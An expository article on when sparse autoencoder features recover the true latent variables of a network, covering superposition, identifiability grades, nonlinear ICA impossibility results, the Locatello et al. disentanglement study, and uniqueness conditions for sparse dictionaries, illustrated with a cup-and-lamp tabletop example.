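# When sparse autoencoder features match the true variables of a model's dynamics

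## Sparse dictionaries, hidden variables and models that predict the effects of actions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. People who use them usually name the directions, with labels such as "Arabic text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", and in doing so claim that the network has a variable there. Statisticians have studied such claims for decades under the heading of identifiability, the question of when data determine the hidden quantities behind them and when several incompatible sets fit equally well.

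The claim matters most for networks that track a changing situation and predict how an action will affect it, such as a transformer trained on board-game moves, a simulator learned from video, or a robot's control policy. A variable in such a network should change when a relevant action occurs and stay the same otherwise, so a researcher can test whether a feature follows this pattern as well as whether its name sounds right.

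### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

For each input, a network layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point x in a space with one dimension per unit, or neuron. In language models, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. They called this superposition and demonstrated it in very small networks. One network compressed five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When every feature was active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When features were rare, it stored more than two, because rare features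 seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Whether large models work this way is less certain, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there is no shortage of dimensions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

If superposition holds, the task is to find the directions. An SAE looks for them through the approximation

x ≈ Dz + b

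Here D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the learned directions, or atoms. It usually has several times more atoms than x has dimensions. The code z holds one weight per atom, nearly all of them zero, and the atoms with non-zero weight form the support. The vector b is a constant offset. A second learned matrix W produces the code in a single step, z = σ(W(x − b)), where σ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts D, W and b to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − (Dz + b)‖² over a very large number of activations.

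Reconstruction alone would be too easy with so many atoms, so a sparsity rule limits how many the code may use. The original rule adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant. Counting the active atoms would be more direct, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The designer also fixes each atom's length at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the atoms to compensate, without making the code sparser.

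The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single unit-length atom is present with true strength c, and let z be its weight in the code. Minimising (c − z)² + λz gives z = c − λ/2, so every weight is too small by the same amount, and any feature weaker than λ/2 is dropped. The TopK rule avoids this by keeping the k largest weights as they are and setting the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150.

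In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and researchers have since scaled the method to dictionaries of tens of millions of atoms. The objective, which has changed little, is to reconstruct x using few atoms. It does not refer to the environment that produced the data or to what the network's later layers do with x, so the claim that an atom corresponds to either needs separate evidence.

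### Latent variables and the grades of identifiability

As an example, suppose a camera films a table holding a cup, at position p along a line, and a lamp with brightness b. (The SAE's offset is zero in this example, so b always means brightness.) Each frame contains thousands of pixel values, all determined by p and b. These two numbers are the latent variables, s = (p, b), and the unknown map g that turns them into pixels is the mixing function. A network that takes the frames as input applies a further map to the pixels, so its activations are also a function of p and b.

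"Disentanglement" is the usual machine-learning name for getting such variables back one by one, though Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, consider the term vague. They use the statistical definition instead. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of observations must be the same setting:

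P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

Their example of a failure is a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Programs with μ = 1, σ = 2 and μ = 2, σ = 4 therefore print statistically identical sequences, and no number of flips can distinguish them. The problem is in the model, so a better training algorithm can't fix it.

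Strict identifiability is more than most people need. Nobody minds if a method returns the cup's position in inches rather than centimetres. Theorists therefore prove recovery up to a stated ambiguity, and the size of that ambiguity decides what the result is worth. Write ŝ for the learned variables:

| Grade | Relation to the true variables | What one might get on the tabletop |
| --- | --- | --- |
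| Exact | ŝ = s | p and b, in that order and in their own units |
| Component-wise | each learned variable is one true variable, up to order, sign or rescaling | −3b and 2p |
| Up to rotation | ŝ = Qs for some unknown rotation Q | (p + b)/√2 and (b − p)/√2 |

Some theorems in the component-wise family give slightly weaker guarantees. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) recovers each variable up to its own invertible distortion, so a learned variable might be p³ instead of p, but it would still depend only on the cup.

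A rotation does more harm. If p and b are independent Gaussians, each with mean zero and variance one, then u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (b − p)/√2 have the same joint distribution as p and b. Any criterion that depends only on the distribution of the learned variables will therefore score the two pairs the same, even though u and v each mix the cup's variable with the lamp's. In factor analysis, a much older method, this is called the "factor rotation" problem. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) has the same ambiguity, since its theorem guarantees the true latent state only up to a rotation or reflection. With an arbitrary nonlinear mixing function, unlabelled and unordered data do not guarantee even that much.

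### Adding actions

A world model encodes observations into a state and predicts how that state changes. If actions enter the prediction, its core is a transition rule

s′ = f(s, a)

which gives the next state s′ from the current state s and the chosen action a. On the tabletop there are two actions. "Push" moves the cup by some distance δ and leaves the lamp alone: (p, b) becomes (p + δ, b). "Dim" lowers the lamp by ε and leaves the cup alone: (p, b) becomes (p, b − ε).

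*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a world model as faithful if it meets two conditions. First, encoding the current state and then predicting the effect of an action must give the same result as taking the action and then encoding the outcome. Second, no two distinct states of the environment may share an encoding.

A model could instead have internal variables u and v. Push changes u by +δ/√2 and v by −δ/√2, and Dim changes both by −ε/√2. These rules are as exact as the originals and the encoding loses no information, so the model is perfectly faithful. It predicts every future frame as well as a model built on p and b, even though it has no variable for the cup.

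The difference shows up when someone wants to change only one thing. Raising u by δ with v held fixed moves the cup by δ/√2 and brightens the lamp by δ/√2 in the model's state. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example, a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable blends the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife, even when the model predicts well.

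### Three meanings of a "true variable"

People who call an SAE feature real may have any of three claims in mind.

An SAE is repeatable if training it again from a different random start gives the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) formalizes this by defining an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data yield approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. The definition includes the codes because two SAEs can share a dictionary and still describe the same activation with different atoms.

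A feature can also match the world, meaning that it corresponds to a variable of the environment that generated the data. This is usually called structural identifiability, to distinguish it from statistical identifiability, which concerns repeatability. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) traces the distinction back to econometrics. Checking for this match directly requires knowing the true variables, so games and simulators, where these variables are known, are especially useful.

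The last test is whether the model uses the feature. If it does, changing the feature inside the network should change the later computation in the way the proposed variable implies. Barez and colleagues split this test into necessity (deleting the feature removes the concept from the output), sufficiency (activating only the feature makes the concept appear) and specificity (nothing else changes).

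The tabletop shows how easily these come apart.

Suppose that in all the training videos the lamp happens to be bright whenever the cup is on the right. Position and brightness then rise and fall together, and one direction, roughly u, accounts for most of the variation. Every training run may learn this direction. The feature would then be perfectly repeatable because of a coincidence in the videos, but it would match neither the cup's position nor the lamp's brightness. Pushing the cup once while holding the lamp steady would show that position and brightness can change separately.

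Or suppose one atom tracks p exactly, but the part of the network that steers the robot arm gets the cup's position through a different path. Changing the atom's value then has no effect on how the arm moves, because the model doesn't use the feature even though it matches the world.

Conversely, a network trained to sound an alarm when p + b passes a threshold may well compute the sum, u, and use it. Intervening on the atom for u will then trigger the alarm exactly as predicted, even though push and dim both change u and no single object on the table corresponds to it.

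Of the three, repeatability is the one that Nelson and colleagues call a prerequisite for any guarantee of recovering a ground truth. If two runs disagree, at most one can be right. A run might still return p by luck, but nobody could tell which run that was without knowing the true variables.

The usual SAE scores don't establish any of these properties. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data from known features and found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues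 (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on the randomised models got similar reconstruction and interpretability scores to SAEs trained on trained models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a feature's readable description is at most weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

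### Static concepts and dynamic variables

Most of the best-known SAE features are static concepts, such as "a cup is present". This concept is either true or false, can be judged from a single frame, and is false for nearly all images in a varied collection. Sparse coding suits such concepts well because their coefficients can be zero almost all the time.

Position fits less well because the cup is always somewhere, so a variable for p has no natural "off". Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as covering a curved surface of activations with flat patches. Here that could mean one atom each for the left, middle and right of the table, with the single quantity p spread across all three.

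Velocity, contact, whose turn it is in a game and what an action will change raise a further difficulty. A still frame of a moving cup doesn't show its velocity, so the encoder has to infer it from several frames. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained small decoders to read physical quantities out of three kinds of world model, the errors for positions were mostly 0–7% of a decoder's error on shuffled targets. For velocities they were 3–22%, and models that saw only pixels did clearly worse than models given the simulator's state. An SAE can't recover a variable that the activations represent poorly. Contact is difficult for a different reason. It changes the transition rule, because a push moves the cup only if the hand is touching it. What an action *would* change isn't contained in any single observation.

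The choice of variable also matters. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers on the activations, had only 62–75% accuracy in classifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. They reached 99% in classifying whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model represents pieces relative to the player about to move, so its labels flip every turn, unlike the colours a spectator would record.

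### The strong feature hypothesis

SAE research rests on the idea that networks compute with discrete features, each with its own direction. Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two versions of this linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, while in the strong version, all or nearly all of them are. SAE research often also assumes monosemanticity, which means that each atom has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong version and monosemanticity both held, a long enough catalogue of atoms would completely describe the model.

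The picture is attractive partly because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation. A direction is a natural format for such a network because a single neuron in the next layer can detect it with one weighted sum. Plenty of evidence also supports the picture. For instance, increasing the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet steered the model's text towards the bridge. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit theoretical case. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify recovers the latent variables up to a linear map. If those variables are sparse, methods from compressed sensing can then undo the linear map and recover each variable.

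Klindt and colleagues point out a gap in each step. The theorem behind the first step assumes as many dimensions as latent variables, but under superposition there are fewer dimensions than variables. In the second step, an SAE's one-step encoder is too simple to achieve the best possible recovery.

Lee and colleagues collect direct counterexamples to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a small recurrent network stored token position in concentric shells. A defender can answer that these are linear representations of more exotic features, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. But that answer makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model,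 layer, feature and dataset.

Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, accepts the weak version and doubts the rest. One of his worries is that a large dictionary may memorise combinations. Three colours and three shapes need only six atoms, but a large dictionary could learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The training objective can favour this. Suppose the cup has three possible places and the lamp three settings, each with its own unit-length direction at right angles to the rest. Describing "cup left, lamp bright" with two atoms incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ, while a single atom for the combination incurs only √2λ, about 1.41λ. In the nine-atom dictionary, push and dim each switch one atom off and another on, and no atom represents the cup's position alone.

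He also objects to judging atoms one at a time by the inputs that activate them. A counter inside a loop has a clear role in a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who looked only at inputs would dismiss it as noise.

Smith's deepest objection, which he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that knowledge may have no explicit representation at all. A chess program may represent the board explicitly, but its knowledge of how a knight moves need not be stored as an item. It can consist in what the circuits do with the board. The argument is about what is possible and leaves open how often real networks work that way. It matters for world models because the transition rule f is the counterpart of the knight's move, and a network can carry out f through its weights, while an SAE decomposes only activations. A dictionary could contain a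 clean atom for the cup's position and another for the lamp's brightness, but none for the fact that a push moves the cup and leaves the lamp alone.

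## Why unlabelled data alone cannot single out the true variables

Suppose a learning algorithm gets unlimited frames from the tabletop camera, but no captions, time order or record of anyone's actions. It may still fail to find the cup's position and the lamp's brightness, because other pairs of variables explain the frames equally well.

The rotated pair u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (b − p)/√2 is the simplest example. When p and b are independent standard Gaussians (mean zero, variance one), their joint density is

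(1/2π) exp(−(p² + b²)/2)

which depends only on p² + b². The rotation preserves this sum and leaves areas unchanged, so u and v have the same joint density. (Writing the second variable as (p − b)/√2 flips its sign and changes nothing else.)

A model built on u and v needs one extra step in its decoder, the part that turns variables back into frames. It must compute p = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2 before applying the mixing function g. This model gives every frame the same probability as the model built on p and b. Likelihood, correlation, mutual information and closeness to a Gaussian therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, however many frames we collect.

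### Nonlinear mixing closes the usual way out

Gaussians are a special case, and statisticians have long known how to separate non-Gaussian variables. Suppose instead that p and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a square, while u and v fill a diamond, the same square turned by 45 degrees. When u is near its maximum, v has to be near zero, so u and v are dependent and a test of independence can reject them.

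Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. If the mixing is linear and the variables are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA recovers each variable up to order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. The intuition they give is that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than its parts are, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones.

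In 1952 Darmois also showed why independence is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear. Keep the blended variable u, and replace v by its percentile rank among all frames that have the same u. In the diamond, v is spread evenly between −(√2 − |u|) and √2 − |u|, so the rank is

t = 1/2 + v / (2(√2 − |u|))

For every value of u, t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so t is independent of u. Together u and t determine v, and therefore p and b, so no information is lost. An algorithm that looks for independent variables cannot rule out u and t, although each of them depends on both the cup and the lamp. The same construction works from any other starting blend. A final nonlinear rescaling of each variable can give it any distribution, including that of p or b, so non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the true variables.

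Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalised the construction in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*. They proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and they showed how to build families of them. In the conference version, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), they also showed that the solution is unique up to a rotation if there are two variables, the mixing function preserves angles, and some further assumptions hold.

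### Complete entanglement

By 2018, machine-learning researchers had proposed several methods for disentangling images without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no such method can succeed on arbitrary data, and then measured how well the existing ones did.

Their theorem starts from two or more latent variables s = (s₁, …, s_d) that are independent and have a joint density. It guarantees infinitely many invertible maps f, from the range of s to itself, with these properties:

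- f(s) has the same joint distribution as s.
- Every partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂sⱼ is non-zero almost everywhere, so each new variable responds to every old one.

The proof builds f in four steps.

1. Replace each variable by its percentile rank, a number between 0 and 1. The ranks are independent and uniform.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function to each rank. This gives independent standard Gaussians.
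3. Multiply them by an orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries. As on the tabletop, the results are still independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Only step 3 mixes the variables, and there are infinitely many choices of A. Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2wwᵀ, where w is a unit vector whose first entry is √α, and α can be any number between 0 and 0.5. With two variables, α ≈ 0.146 gives the cup-and-lamp blend, apart from order and sign.

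For example, suppose p and b are each uniform between 0 and 1, and step 3 uses the 45-degree rotation. When p and b are both 0.5, the new variables are also both 0.5. If only the cup moves, so that p becomes 0.9, the new variables become (0.82, 0.18). If only the lamp brightens, so that b becomes 0.9, they become (0.82, 0.82). Changing either object alters both new variables, yet across all frames the new variables are as uniform and independent as p and b.

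Two different worlds can produce frames with the same distribution. In one, the frames come from s through g. In the other, they come from ŝ = f(s) through a mixing function that first undoes f and then applies g. A method that uses only the frames cannot determine which world produced them. If its representation separates the variables in s, it must entangle those in ŝ, so it fails in at least one of the worlds. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this remains true with infinite data. By contrast, with labels, even a nearest-neighbour classifier converges on the right answer as the data grow.

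The theorem covers only independent latent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. More importantly, it concerns *arbitrary* data, and real scenes may have some structure that makes p and b easier for a network to learn than the blends. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the model needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency towards some solutions, to arrive at a particular one. They also conclude that the bias has to suit the data or the solution will be wrong.

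### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods of the time, all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable, and its loss pulls the variables towards independent standard Gaussians. The six versions added or reweighted terms in the loss to encourage disentanglement.

The researchers trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of the six methods, six strengths of the added term, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets. All the models had the same architecture, with ten latent variables. The images came with their true variables, such as an object's size and position, so the researchers could use six metrics to score how well each model had separated them.

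The added terms mostly made the sampled latent variables less correlated, as intended, but this did not reliably lead to good disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

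This would matter less if we could pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error and the correlation among latent variables, and found no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried choosing a setting on labelled data and reusing it elsewhere. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

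| Where the setting came from | At least as good as random |
| --- | --- |
| Same data set, same metric | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different metric | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same metric | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different metric | 54.9% |

Random choice would score at least 50% here, so a setting that had worked on one data set was only a little better than a guess on another. One would expect these results if many blends have nearly the same loss and the seed determines which one training reaches. Imperfect optimisation could also explain some of the scatter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

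*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. It found systematic disagreements between the metrics even when labels were available, so how a model is judged depends partly on which definition of disentanglement one adopts.

The 2020 commentary mentions one more idea for choosing runs without labels, a heuristic based on stability. Such a heuristic tests only repeatability, though.

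### What later work changed

Both impossibility results still stand. Since then, researchers have worked out a number of extra assumptions that are enough to escape them.

One option is to record a circumstance of each frame, such as which of two rooms it came from. Suppose p and b both have variance one in the first room, but the lamp varies more in the second, so b has variance four there. The pair u and v is as good as p and b in the first room. In the second, u and v have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which shows that they are blends, since p and b are independent in both rooms. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* proves a general result of this kind for deep networks, and attributes the failure of earlier VAEs to using a single distribution for the latent variables in all circumstances. The time order of the frames and records of actions can also supply the missing information.

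Another option is to restrict the mixing function. Some restriction is usually necessary because, as Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) point out in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, several families of false solutions otherwise fit the data perfectly. But a restriction can be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that requiring the Jacobian, the matrix of the mixing function's partial derivatives, to be orthogonal everywhere leaves only linear functions.

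A different kind of sparsity from an SAE's can help here. Rhodes and Lee reported in 2021 that an L1 penalty on the decoder's Jacobian helps break the rotational symmetry of VAEs, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a theoretical justification. The penalty is low when each latent variable affects few pixels. If the lamp lights only its own corner of the frame, p affects the cup's pixels and b affects the lamp's, while u and v each affect both sets, so the penalty is about 41% higher for u and v. If the lamp also lights the cup, this difference can shrink or disappear.

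Even unlabelled, unordered images can be enough. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* trains a plain autoencoder and then applies linear ICA to its latent variables. The guarantee assumes that the map from the true variables to the images roughly preserves distances. Blends of the kind in Locatello and colleagues' proof do not preserve them. In the uniform example above, f moves the point (0.9, 0.9) closer to the centre of the square, from a distance of 0.57 to 0.47, and moves (0.9, 0.5) farther away, from 0.40 to 0.45.

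This recipe achieved state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks, so the 2019 experiment no longer shows what unsupervised methods can do. The theorem still holds because it makes no assumption about distances.

### Does the theorem apply to sparse autoencoders?

SAEs learn from unlabelled activations, and different training runs often give different features. This resembles the non-identifiability in the 2019 study, as Nelson and colleagues note, but that study's theorem doesn't rule out SAEs recovering the true variables. The theorem allows the decoder to be any invertible function and doesn't assume sparsity, whereas an SAE has a linear decoder, x ≈ Dz, and a code z with few non-zero entries.

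The linear decoder rules out most of the theorem's counterexamples, because undoing f usually requires a nonlinear decoder. It does not rule out linear blends, since for any rotation Q, the dictionary DQᵀ with the code Qz reconstructs x as well as D with z. Sparsity can rule out these blends. The code (1, 0) has one active atom and an L1 norm of 1. Rotating it into u and v gives (0.71, −0.71), which has two active atoms and an L1 norm of 1.41. An SAE's training objective can therefore distinguish two descriptions that a likelihood could not.

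Neither a linear decoder nor sparsity is enough on its own. A linear decoder can't rule out the Gaussian rotation, because the rotation is itself linear. Sparsity alone also fails. Suppose a knife and a fork are each absent from 90% of frames, independently, and otherwise have a size spread evenly between 0 and 1. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a variable that is exactly zero most of the time has no density, but a similar construction works. Whenever only one of the two is present and its size exceeds 0.5, we swap the values, so that (0.8, 0) becomes (0, 0.8). This preserves the joint distribution and the number of non-zero values in every frame. But when only one object is present, the first variable now stands for either a small knife or a large fork. Only a nonlinear decoder can undo the swap, because a linear one uses the same direction for small and large values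 of a variable.

Under both assumptions, an SAE resembles linear ICA much more than nonlinear ICA. Hyvärinen and colleagues see only two real differences between ICA and a probabilistic form of dictionary learning, which has more components than the data have dimensions and includes noise. Under suitable conditions, a sparse linear dictionary is unique. This argument is the best reply to anyone who cites the 2019 theorem against SAEs, but it works only if the assumptions hold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly describes an SAE's atoms as candidate estimates of a network's feature directions, and states that identifying those directions depends on further conditions.

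When the data don't fit the sparsity assumption, a sparsity penalty can select the wrong variables. Suppose again that p and b are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that the activations contain them along two perpendicular unit-length directions. For simplicity, negative weights are allowed. The average L1 norm is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the code (p, b) and 0.94 for (u, v), the lowest of any rotation. Both codes reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training selects the blended variables, u and v, because their penalty is lower. Better optimisation or more data would make this outcome more reliable.

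The activations may also not be a linear mixture of the true variables. The true variables pass through both g and the network's own nonlinear layers before the SAE receives them as activations. If the network has not undone g, the impossibility results apply again at this earlier stage, and no linear dictionary can undo the nonlinear mixing that remains.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give conditions under which training a classifier makes the part of a layer's activations that affects the classification linear in the latent variables. They assume that the log-odds between any two labels are a linear function of the latent variables. Let n′ be the number of independent linear combinations of these variables on which the labels depend. The result holds if the layer has at least n′ dimensions and training reaches the global optimum. With fewer dimensions, the best encoder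 is generally nonlinear. In an experiment with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones in layers with fewer than eight dimensions, and the two kinds did equally well with eight or more.

The earlier argument by Klindt and colleagues required as many dimensions as latent variables. Zhou and Klindt partly remove this restriction by allowing more latent variables than dimensions, provided the labels depend on few enough combinations of them. If the latent variables are also sparse, and the combinations keep different sparse states distinct, sparse coding can recover each variable. If a lamp's brightness had no effect on any label, the combinations would not distinguish states that differ only in that brightness.

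The result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it relies on labels to unmix the variables. The next word serves as a comparable label for a language model, but real text may not meet the log-linear assumption. Recovery was also imperfect in Zhou and Klindt's synthetic tests. A decoder trained on the true latent variables reconstructed them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without that supervision reached a correlation of about 0.86 with them when one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse with more. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their theory is whether a true sparse process underlies real data, which perhaps no amount of data can settle.

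## When a sparse dictionary is unique

An SAE has to find a dictionary and also a code for each activation, and either can be ambiguous. Even if the dictionary is known exactly, an activation may have several equally sparse codes. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, deals with this problem. Dictionary-learning theory deals with the case where only the activations are known and several dictionaries may fit them.

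### One dictionary, two codes

Take three unit-length atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 1) has two codes:

(2, 1) = 2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + √2 d₃

Both decompositions are exact and use two atoms with positive weights. A TopK rule with k = 2 does not distinguish between them. An L1 penalty favours the second because its weights add up to 2.41 instead of 3. If the atoms stand for a cup, a lamp and a knife, and the frame shows a cup and a lamp, the second decomposition identifies the wrong objects.

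Subtracting one code from the other gives (1, 1, −√2), which the dictionary maps to zero. Two codes with k atoms each can differ in at most 2k places, so they can represent the same vector only if some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. The smallest number of linearly dependent atoms is the dictionary's spark. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) states that codes with at most k atoms are unique if and only if k is less than half the spark. In this example, no two atoms are parallel but all three are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and only one-atom codes are guaranteed to be unique. Zhou and Klindt impose this condition when they require different sparse states to stay distinct after compression.

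Computing the spark requires searching through combinations of atoms. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, is much easier to compute. Codes with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms are unique, and minimising the L1 norm finds them. In the example, μ is 0.71 and the bound is 1.21, so the guarantee again covers only codes that use one atom.

For SAEs this bound is weak. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and used 40 atoms per code. Any dictionary of this size has a coherence of at least 0.033, so the bound can guarantee uniqueness only for codes of at most 15 atoms.

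The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of atoms. A dictionary has it at order k and level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k non-zero weights. Any k atoms then behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If the property holds at order 2k with δ below 1, the dictionary can't map the difference between two k-atom codes to zero, so the codes are unique. The property also helps with noise. Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, used it to show that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the recovered code.

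Random dictionaries very probably have the property once the number of dimensions exceeds some constant times k log(n/k), where n is the number of atoms. For 40 atoms out of 4,096, k log(n/k) is about 185, well below 768, though the number of dimensions required also depends on the constant. This result doesn't cover trained dictionaries, which aren't random, and computing δ for a given dictionary is intractable in general.

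All these guarantees cover the worst case. According to *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), if the atoms overlap little, a typical point built from a random set of them is unlikely to have another equally sparse code, even when the number of active atoms is nearly proportional to the dimension. This makes unique codes more plausible at k = 40, provided that atoms occur together more or less at random, but the position and velocity of a moving cup do not occur together at random.

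### Finding the dictionary as well

Suppose the dictionary is unknown and every frame shows two of three objects, a cup, a lamp and a knife, each with its own direction in three-dimensional space. Frames with the cup and the lamp fill one plane, frames with the cup and the knife fill another, and the two planes cross along the cup's direction. Any other dictionary that uses two atoms per frame must reproduce the same planes, and therefore the same lines where they cross. If the cup and the lamp only ever appeared together, no other plane would cross theirs along either object's direction, and any two independent directions in their plane would reconstruct the frames equally well.

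Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a theorem that formalizes this picture in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that the spark exceeds 2k and that, for every possible set of k atoms, the data contain k + 1 samples that combine those atoms with random weights. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs each sample from k atoms matches the original up to the order and scaling of its atoms, regardless of which algorithm found it.

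The condition applies to "every possible set" of atoms, and there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. It is a sufficient condition, and later results need far less data. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) covers dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions. If a fixed share of the weights is zero and the data are well spread, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. This result doesn't cover most SAEs, which usually have more atoms than dimensions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) works with a limited family of supports and allows noise. In its simulations with small families, success became very likely at a small fraction of the sample size that the proof requires. The proven sample counts are therefore probably much higher than necessary, but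 the supports still have to overlap in enough different ways to isolate each atom.

### The theorems of Nelson and colleagues

Nelson and colleagues apply these ideas to SAEs. Their definition of near-identifiability requires independent training runs to agree on both the dictionary and the codes under the same reordering of the atoms.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows why the definition has to mention both the dictionary and the codes. For k = 2, their dictionary includes the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and two more in the same plane, in the directions (1, κ) and (κ, 1), where 0 < κ < 1. Each pair spans the plane, so every point in it has one code on each pair. For any encoder, there is another continuous encoder that gives the same reconstructions but has different supports on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but different codes.

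The theorem proves that such a dictionary exists but doesn't show that training produces one. The construction puts all its atoms in a k-dimensional subspace, and some of the alternative codes need negative weights, which a standard TopK SAE doesn't allow. The three-atom example is still ambiguous under that restriction because both of its codes are positive.

Theorem 3.6 is the positive result. Two SAEs agree, up to small errors, if both meet these conditions:

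- Approximate isometry. The isometry bound holds, with δ below 1, for the combined supports of any two inputs that actually occur. Combinations of atoms that never arise don't matter.
- Richness. For each atom, there are two inputs whose supports have that atom in common and no other.
- Diversity. Among inputs with the same support, the k weights vary in all k directions and fill some volume.
- Low error. Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input to within a small ε.

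The proof extends the argument about crossing planes to allow for error. It matches each flat patch of one SAE to a patch of the other, then uses the intersections between patches to match individual atoms. The remaining disagreement shrinks in proportion to ε. Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help formalise the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and found in the process that their original diversity condition was too weak. The condition given above is the corrected one.

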